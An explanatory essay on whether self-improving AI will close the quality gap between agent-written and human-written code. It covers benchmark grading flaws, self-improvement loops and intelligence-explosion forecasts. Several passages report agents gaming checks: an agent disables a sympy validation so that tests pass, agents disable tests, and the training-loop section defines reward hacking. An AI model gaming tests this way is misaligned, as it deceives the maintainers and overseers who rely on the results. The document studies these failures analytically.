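# Will self-improving AI close the quality gap in software engineering? What coding benchmarks show

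## What the quality gap is and how coding agents are tested

A coding agent is a language model that can repeatedly read files, edit code and run commands until it reports that its task is finished. Agents now pass most of the automatic tests researchers have built to measure programming skill, but experienced engineers still reject much of the code agents write. Some observers expect this quality gap to vanish once AI systems do more to improve themselves. Others expect it to shrink slowly, or only for some kinds of work.

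A small change to jsonschema, an open-source C++ project, shows what the engineers object to. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the task, which belongs to a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The agent had to write one helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it everywhere the program issues a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The project's maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper, roughly like this:

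```
LOG_WARNING() << "line one\n"
              << "line two\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently sent only the first line through it:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "line one\n";
std::cerr << "line two\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test that compares output will pass both. But the model's version works correctly only while `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. If someone later points the helper at a log file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest to the terminal. The maintainer had required the single-call form, so the patch failed.

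The quality gap is how far AI-written software falls short of what skilled engineers would accept into a project and be able to maintain. Contributors usually submit a proposed change for review as a pull request. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, then decides whether to merge it.

### What reviewers look for

A code change must behave correctly and leave the rest of the program working, and automatic tests can check much of both. The change should also include its own tests, which must be able to fail when the code is wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. Some of the new tests already passed on the unfixed code, so they could not verify the fix. Lu and colleagues guard against this by running the agent's tests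 on the original code and requiring them to fail.

Scope matters because somebody has to read the change. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes pull requests from agents that combined several purposes and grew too large to review. The code also has to be readable. The checklist in MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* includes needless complexity, duplicated code and departures from the project's conventions. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a function that an agent wrote to cut text by grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters, such as an emoji with a skin tone. The function worked, but it was longer than the human version, did not use the project's existing helper for counting clusters, and came without adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take about 15 minutes.

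Security and ease of later change are harder to judge at review because problems often appear after the code is merged. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that the decisive measure of an agent is the burden its code places on a project over time. Agents don't do worse than people on every measure, though. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents with human developers and found that the agents, taken together, introduced fewer security smells, which are patterns that often signal a vulnerability.

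The standard is demanding because a change has to meet every part of it at once. Suppose an agent gets each of seven qualities right nine times in ten, and the failures are independent. It then gets all seven right only about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). Real failures probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but an agent can still be good at every part of the job and produce a mergeable change only half the time.

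The standard also varies between projects. METR chose large, mature ones with hundreds of contributors, and plenty of software has looser rules. Reviewers don't apply the standard uniformly either. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to review human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they would have sent back about a third. Agents should therefore be compared with skilled humans under the same review, not with a 100% approval rate.

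### The model and the scaffold

A coding agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the program around the model that supplies tools, instructions and memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at time *t* as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and divides Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

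The model and scaffold take turns. The model produces text that includes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to what the model reads next. Small design choices in the scaffold matter. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe a scaffold called SWE-agent, whose file viewer shows 100 lines at a time and whose editing tool checks the code for errors. They conclude that the scaffold affects benchmark results as much as the model does. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the scaffolds in current use. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when a chart names only the model.

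### Inside a repository benchmark

Researchers often test agents on tasks from the history of real projects. The best-known collection, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked developers to rewrite the code that starts the PostgreSQL database client so that Django would pass the password through an environment variable.

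To turn this into a task, the builders restore the code to its state just before the merge. The agent receives that snapshot and the text of the issue, but not the human fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. The agent explores and edits the files. When it stops, the difference between its files and the snapshot is its patch.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass after the human fix, so they check for the behaviour the issue requested. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, and are included to catch damage to existing features. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

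### How grading goes wrong

A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, as happened in the Django task. Environment variables have to be text, so the human fix converts the password to text with `str()`. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, because the hidden test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. A numeric password would have exposed the error. The paper calls this a semantic blind spot, where the test runs the relevant code but with inputs too simple to reveal mistakes. In other tasks the tests never run the changed code, which the paper calls a coverage gap.

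A patch can remove a bug's symptom without fixing the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a case from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In one mode, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating ordinary geometric points. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the error and let the tests pass, but sympy would then also accept points whose coordinates were imaginary. Wang and colleagues also point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still count as correct.

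Better tests help, but Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Proof* that no finite set of tests can show that code is correct on the inputs it leaves out. For each task, they wrote a formal specification, which states mathematically what the code must do on every permitted input. They found counterexamples to patches that had passed every hidden test.

A false negative is a correct solution that the grader rejects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two cases. An issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for type hints to appear in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes the tests. In a sympy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one. Agents often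 fix that bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

Such mismatches arise because developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that these tests can be too strict as a general standard for solving the task. It isn't always obvious which unstated requirements are unfair. Engineers regularly pick up conventions from neighbouring code, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists unstated constraints among the things that models handle badly. A benchmark can fairly leave out requirements that a competent newcomer would find in the repository, but it should state any function name that an agent would otherwise have to guess.

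A stricter test that catches more bad patches may also reject more good ones. Some newer benchmarks therefore test the grader before they test any agent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) requires every grader to give full marks to a reference solution and none to the untouched code. For nearly half the tasks, the grader must also correctly sort a set of control patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate cheats.

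None of this would have caught the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, whose behaviour was correct. For such faults, Lu and colleagues use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for work that cannot be judged by tests alone. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A language model grades the softer criteria, such as readability, by comparing the patch with a written description. This lets a benchmark measure more, but the grader is much harder to check than a unit test.

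Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam questions in advance, which helps them even though they may not memorise the answers. It is hard to avoid when tasks come from public repositories. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Contamination can therefore help a model pass a test that would unfairly fail an equally skilled model that hasn't seen the solution. To limit contamination, Pigott publishes 24 tasks and keeps 76 private.

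A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between models. The practical ceiling may be below 100%, because some tasks have broken tests. Saturation is evidence of skill at the tasks in the set. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers checked. Brand and Denain describe these tasks as small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories, which leaves out system design and most large new features.

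### Three self-improvement loops

AI systems can help improve themselves in three ways that are relevant to code. One is a scaffold loop, in which an agent rewrites its own scaffold. For example, an agent that keeps missing functions near the end of long files might edit its file viewer, retry a batch of tasks and keep the new viewer if it solves more of them. In the notation above, Σ changes and θ does not, so the base model keeps the same weights but has better tools. Ren and colleagues note that such changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the model.

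In a training loop, a model attempts thousands of programming tasks, some of which it may have written itself, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. The scaffold stays the same, and in the simple case so do the training algorithm and the tests that supply the reward.

The grading errors above do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. If the Django task is in the training set, a patch without `str()` earns the same reward as a correct one. Over many tasks, such errors can teach a model reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A test of printed output would also reward the two `LOG_WARNING()` versions equally, so training on that test would not teach the model to prefer the version the maintainer wanted.

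In a research loop, AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. For example, agents might compare a dozen ways of filtering training data over a weekend, and the company would then use the best one to train its next model. The agents' own weights and scaffold stay the same, but the next model improves and can differ in almost any way, from its data to its training algorithm. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described machines that design more capable machines. METR notes that, according to some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

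### Two questions that people run together

The quality gap could narrow without self-improving AI. METR's maintainers judged a single attempt from each agent, whereas human contributors usually revise after feedback, and METR thought better prompting would likely resolve many of the remaining problems. Human researchers may also find better training methods. METR also raises the possibility that open-source projects will change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code, which would shrink the measured gap even if the code stayed the same.

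Self-improvement could also work as intended and still leave much of the gap, if agents get steadily better at passing tests without getting better at writing code that people can maintain.

The difference between ordinary engineering and a scaffold loop is sometimes slight. An engineer who writes a page of project conventions for an agent to follow is doing ordinary engineering, but if the agent writes the same page after studying its rejected pull requests and keeps it for later tasks, that is a small scaffold loop.

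Comparing agents' work with that of skilled engineers, at review and in the months after, is enough to show whether the gap is closing. Showing that a loop caused the improvement requires a second comparison, with the same system without the loop. This is fairly easy for a scaffold loop, because researchers can run the base model with the old and new scaffolds on tasks that weren't used in the rewriting. A training loop has to be compared with a model trained on other material with the same computing budget. The research loop is the hardest to isolate, because it has to be compared with the model the company would have built without AI's help, and that model was never built.

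## The case that self-improvement will close the gap quickly

People who expect the quality gap to close soon mostly think AI's contribution to its own research will close it. They argue that coding agents are already good enough to speed up AI research, which produces better models sooner, and that those models speed up research again. They expect the better models to also improve on qualities reviewers care about, such as scope, readability and ease of later change, even though no benchmark scored them on those qualities.

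Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) draws on the company's own experience to argue that AI is speeding up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models whether that speedup would be self-reinforcing. The AI Futures Project has forecast when coding and research will be automated. All three focus on AI progress in general, and they give far less attention to how better models would lead to better code than to how the models would improve.

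### From coding agents to faster research

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Its model Claude now writes most of the code the company merges. Anthropic also reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified, but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

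Anthropic argues that Claude can speed up AI progress even if it never develops the judgement to choose good goals, which sceptics may see as the part that matters. Most progress, it says, comes from researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. If people choose the directions and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more work than before, so progress speeds up. Anthropic suspects that Claude will develop good judgement, just as earlier models learned to explain jokes, but calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it.

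How much a company gains from agents depends on the work that stays slow. Suppose agents do 90% of a project ten times as fast, and people do the other 10% at the old speed. The project takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes about five times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would only raise that to ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As its engineers pushed more code, human review became a bottleneck. The quality gap is therefore one of the reasons the research loop is slow, because as long as people have to check agents' code carefully, the loop can't run much faster than they can read it.

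Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because returns to scale diminish or chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge the results. In the third, which Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and says its evidence points to the second. It says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and that "we are not there yet". But the quality gap could close quickly without it, if a large speedup under human direction were enough.

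### The feedback model

A one-off speedup doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more effort. Forethought asks whether the supply of AI researchers would grow fast enough to offset that extra effort if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. If it did, Forethought would call the result a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything except the hardware: network designs, training algorithms, data and scaffolds.

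Forethought starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing down, which Forethought calls a fizzle. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

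In the general version, let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Once AI does all the research, monthly research effort grows in proportion to S, because more efficient software lets the company run more copies. Let r be the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, the total effort so far.

To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to supply it, so:

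time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.5, this is 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last. When r is 0.7, it is about 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer. The table shows how quickly the difference grows if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
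|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 3.3 months |

The initial 30-day doubling time is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and supposes that large numbers of automated researchers might cut that to a month or two. From that start, progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. If r is 0.7, for example, S grows about 30-fold in the first year. For any r above 1, the formula taken literally gives infinite progress in a finite time. In reality r would fall as software approached physical limits, but Forethought sees no good reason to think that the first systems able to do all the research will already be close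 to those limits.

So a great deal depends on r, which nobody has measured well. Forethought relies largely on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in several fields. Epoch's median for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Forethought raises the figure to between 1 and 4, since these estimates leave out gains from scaffolds and new capabilities. It then lowers the figure to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power for experiments grew in the historical data but doesn't grow in the model.

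That final range covers every row of the table. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware is fixed and people don't prevent it, which is about the strongest conclusion the numbers support. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* frames the same question as "foom" or "fizzle". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because the work so far has used flawed data and models.

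A shortage of chips for experiments could slow the loop even if r is high, and so could the time needed to train a new model, which can take months. On chips, Forethought replies that researchers can often learn from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. On training time, Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can finish the run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but treats both obstacles as open questions.

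### From better models to better code

S measures efficiency, which can rise without improving the code a model writes. If S doubles and the model's habits stay the same, a company can run twice as many copies of the agent that sent half of each jsonschema warning to the wrong place, but every copy will write the same patch. Forethought also counts new capabilities, and treats an improvement as doubling S if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. But a model could score well on that measure by designing better experiments while its code remained just as hard to maintain.

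The step to better code therefore needs its own evidence, and the most direct evidence for this case comes from Anthropic. It defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. On the second criterion, Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. The company expects it to be better within the year. The opinions of these engineers carry some weight because they have to work with the code afterwards. But Anthropic admits there isn't full consensus among them, and they are judging their own company's product on its own codebase. A blind comparison of human and AI changes would be much stronger evidence.

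As AI work gets cheaper, developers can also afford more checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. A rise in S can thus improve software without any change in the model that writes it. The figure covers only bugs, though, and a reviewer that is good at finding them may still let needless complexity through.

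Anthropic also argues more generally that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve. If good engineering depends mostly on general ability, a better model should write more maintainable code even without being trained to, but it may not if models improve mainly at what their training rewards. Forethought's feedback model can't show which is true, because it represents ability as a single quantity. Researchers could also use faster research to work on maintainability directly, but only if they can tell when they are succeeding.

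### When the forecasters expect it

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Its arrival might mean the quality gap has closed, since a company that let its engineers go would need agents that could maintain its software. But the definition compares having only AI with having only people, so a company could prefer the AI because it writes fifty times as much code, even if a skilled engineer would still write each piece better.

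The group's preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2, guessed that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and treated an uplift of 20 as the threshold for the Automated Coder. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. If uplift in August was instead 1.2, near the top of the range METR found in a study of developers, the same calculation gives spring 2029. METR thought its figures were probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

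Extrapolations from company revenue and from time horizons gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat reassuring, but admitted that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Time horizons are a particularly shaky basis for forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's earlier model has a parameter for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and that changing it could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts almost complete automation of AI research, a more demanding milestone, in about 2032.

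The forecasts have also moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The largest revision came in November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. All the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast most relevant to the quality gap is their 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including software engineering, will arrive before 2028.

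The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They rely more on METR's report than on any other source, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by November. Lifland and colleagues offer several possible explanations but do not reach a firm conclusion about what the model got wrong. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on that model, mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between the second half of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

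### How earlier forecasts turned out

Proponents can also point out that forecasters have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

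Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but they still underestimated progress on benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming contests, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd's revenue forecast may prove too high. Contest scores are also a poor guide to whether anyone could maintain the code, so this record is better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about the quality gap.

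In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that agents would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The margin of error was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours.

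Besides the trend, Cotra's post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence considers how work can be divided. She observes that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between them, but can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If agents can reliably handle 80-hour pieces, teams of agents might be able to build software of almost any size, with some planning and others doing the work. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because projects benefit when everyone on them understands the whole. She put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at only 10%, since models still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. She thought it much more likely within three to five years.

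Some forecasts were about right or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent to one survey had expected 40% on FrontierMath, almost exactly the actual result. The median was also fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, and badly underestimated progress only on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The boldest forecasters have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, has AI take over coding and then reach superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

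## The case that the gap will close slowly or in part

Most people who doubt that the quality gap will close quickly accept that coding agents are improving. Some expect ordinary progress to close the gap over years, without self-accelerating research. Others expect part of it to remain however capable the models become, because nobody can fully specify good work or check whether an agent has produced it.

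The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the milder view in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that models have become central to building their successors, but thinks friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Lambert still thinks AI could become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, and Naam still expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology. On this view, each new model would do better on the things reviewers complain about, but no sudden jump would end the complaints.

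The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, which had an enormous impact, rather than to a new species. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they argue that important parts of software work will remain hard to automate even if models become much more capable. Dex Horthy, who builds tools for engineers working with agents, thinks models don't learn to write maintainable code because of how companies train them.

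### What training can check cheaply

In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) explains how training rewards an agent, using a bug in fastlane, a Ruby project, where a missing check for an empty value crashed the program. Before grading an attempted fix, the trainer undoes any changes to the test files, because agents sometimes disable a test to get it to pass. But the reward still depends only on the tests, so a badly designed fix that passes gets the same reward as a good one, as with the two `LOG_WARNING()` versions. Horthy blames this for habits such as adding needless error handlers and forcing values from one type into another.

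Trainers could penalise bad design if it caused failures quickly. A test suite can check a single change in minutes, but the harm from bad design often appears months later, when someone changes one part of a program and breaks another. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes to a project over six months, and the next feature then takes three days to add. To learn from this, the trainer would need to know how long the feature would have taken in a better-designed version of the project, which doesn't exist. The trainer would then have to work out how much each of the 50 changes contributed to the delay.

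Waiting for real-world results also limits how fast developers can improve other AI products. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that developers need data from failures in real conditions to improve products such as self-driving cars. They have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. A company has similar reasons not to let an agent practise software architecture on its payment system.

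Horthy's own company, HumanLayer, took the risk in July 2025, when it stopped reading the code its agents wrote. Eventually the agents couldn't solve a problem, and while the site was down, Horthy had to investigate code he had stopped reading months earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* describes three or four months in which HumanLayer supervised its agents lightly and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. The agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines, including an elaborate system of four processes passing messages, and the company abandoned all of it. Horthy thinks such problems compound because agents imitate the code they find, so one poor decision leads to more.

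This is one company's experience, with no comparison team of human engineers. Horthy admits he can't prove his wider claim that models have barely improved at maintaining a codebase, because he knows of no good benchmark for it. He later ran newer models on a small part of a benchmark with growing codebases and saw defects accumulate, but he doesn't treat the result as conclusive. He also has a commercial interest. HumanLayer sold software that helps teams review agents' plans and code, and in the talk he advertised forthcoming tools for verifying software quality. According to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*, the company Factory announced in November 2026 that it was acquiring HumanLayer, and Horthy now works there on similar features.

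The research loop may have the same weakness as the training loop. Lambert expects agents to become good at lowering a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but notes that a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers improve many things at once, and Lambert says most of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. Wu (2026) allows for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by separating "narrow" ability at AI research benchmarks from "broad" ability at economically valuable tasks, which would include writing maintainable code.

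People who expect the gap to close quickly can reply that better models will also be better judges of code. Horthy doubts this will be enough, since a model that knew what good code looked like would probably have written it in the first place. But people often notice a clumsy design in someone else's work that they would have missed in their own, and a reviewing model can focus entirely on looking for faults. Horthy accepts that reviewing agents can raise the minimum standard.

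Human experts can also turn some of their judgement into checks. For the first version of FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who identified the blockers in its rubrics. The work took about 40 hours per task, or 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks. That is about three years of full-time work for one person. A training loop may need many thousands of tasks, so the approach will scale only if models can write most of the criteria.

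Trainers may also be able to see the effects of bad design in an afternoon instead of months. An agent could make a long series of changes to a practice project, and the trainer could reward early choices that made later changes easier. This would weaken Horthy's argument considerably, although the agent would learn to prepare only for the kinds of change the trainer included.

### Too many researchers for the experiments

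Even if companies knew how to train for maintainability, AI research might not accelerate as much as the feedback model predicts. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers doesn't produce more chips.

If a lab needs a week of thought to design each experiment and a week of computing to run it, it gets one result every 14 days. With ten times as many researchers, the thinking takes 0.7 days but the computing still takes seven, so the lab gets a result every 7.7 days, 1.8 times as often as before. With a thousand times as many, it gets results almost twice as often, and it can never exceed twice the original rate without more chips or experiments that need less computing. This is Amdahl's law again, because adding researchers doesn't speed up the computing.

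Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general model. Research effort F depends on computing power K and labour L, which includes both people and AI:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight given to computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is below 1, the two are poor substitutes and F has a ceiling no matter how many researchers the lab adds, but F can keep growing if σ is above 1. For the imaginary lab, σ and γ are both 0.5. The table shows research effort with fixed computing power for this lab and for two labs with a higher σ.

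| Number of researchers, relative to the start | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu then assume that the quality of algorithms, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ reflects how much past progress helps or hinders new progress, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is essentially the condition that r exceeds 1 in the feedback model. If σ is below 1, F stops growing, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

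Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave a σ of about 2.6. But frontier models were also growing, so realistic experiments needed more computing. When they counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its best models, instead of its raw computing power, σ came out at about zero.

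One estimate therefore allows an explosion and the other nearly rules it out. Whitfill and Wu don't know which is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

Besides computing, research tasks that AI can't yet do could limit its progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks that can't easily replace one another. The standard growth model treats research labour as one quantity, which implies that enough computer science freshmen could outdo any great researcher, and Tadepalli considers this implausible. In the paper's model, an explosion requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over new ones quickly enough.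 Each rate has to exceed 1 after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, both very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely.

Wu roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. Such calculations are uncertain partly because, as Tadepalli notes, published estimates of efficiency progress vary by a factor of ten.

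Lambert adds that large numbers of agents are hard to use productively. An engineer can gain a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Since computing is expensive, company leaders will still have to decide which experiments to run.

Labs might get around this bottleneck by learning more from small runs, as Forethought suggests. If better AI researchers could get the same information from runs half the size, the imaginary lab's week of computing would shrink to three and a half days, and its maximum speedup would rise from two to four. Whitfill and Wu assume in their model that this skill stays constant. If it improves as AI improves, the maximum speedup could keep rising.

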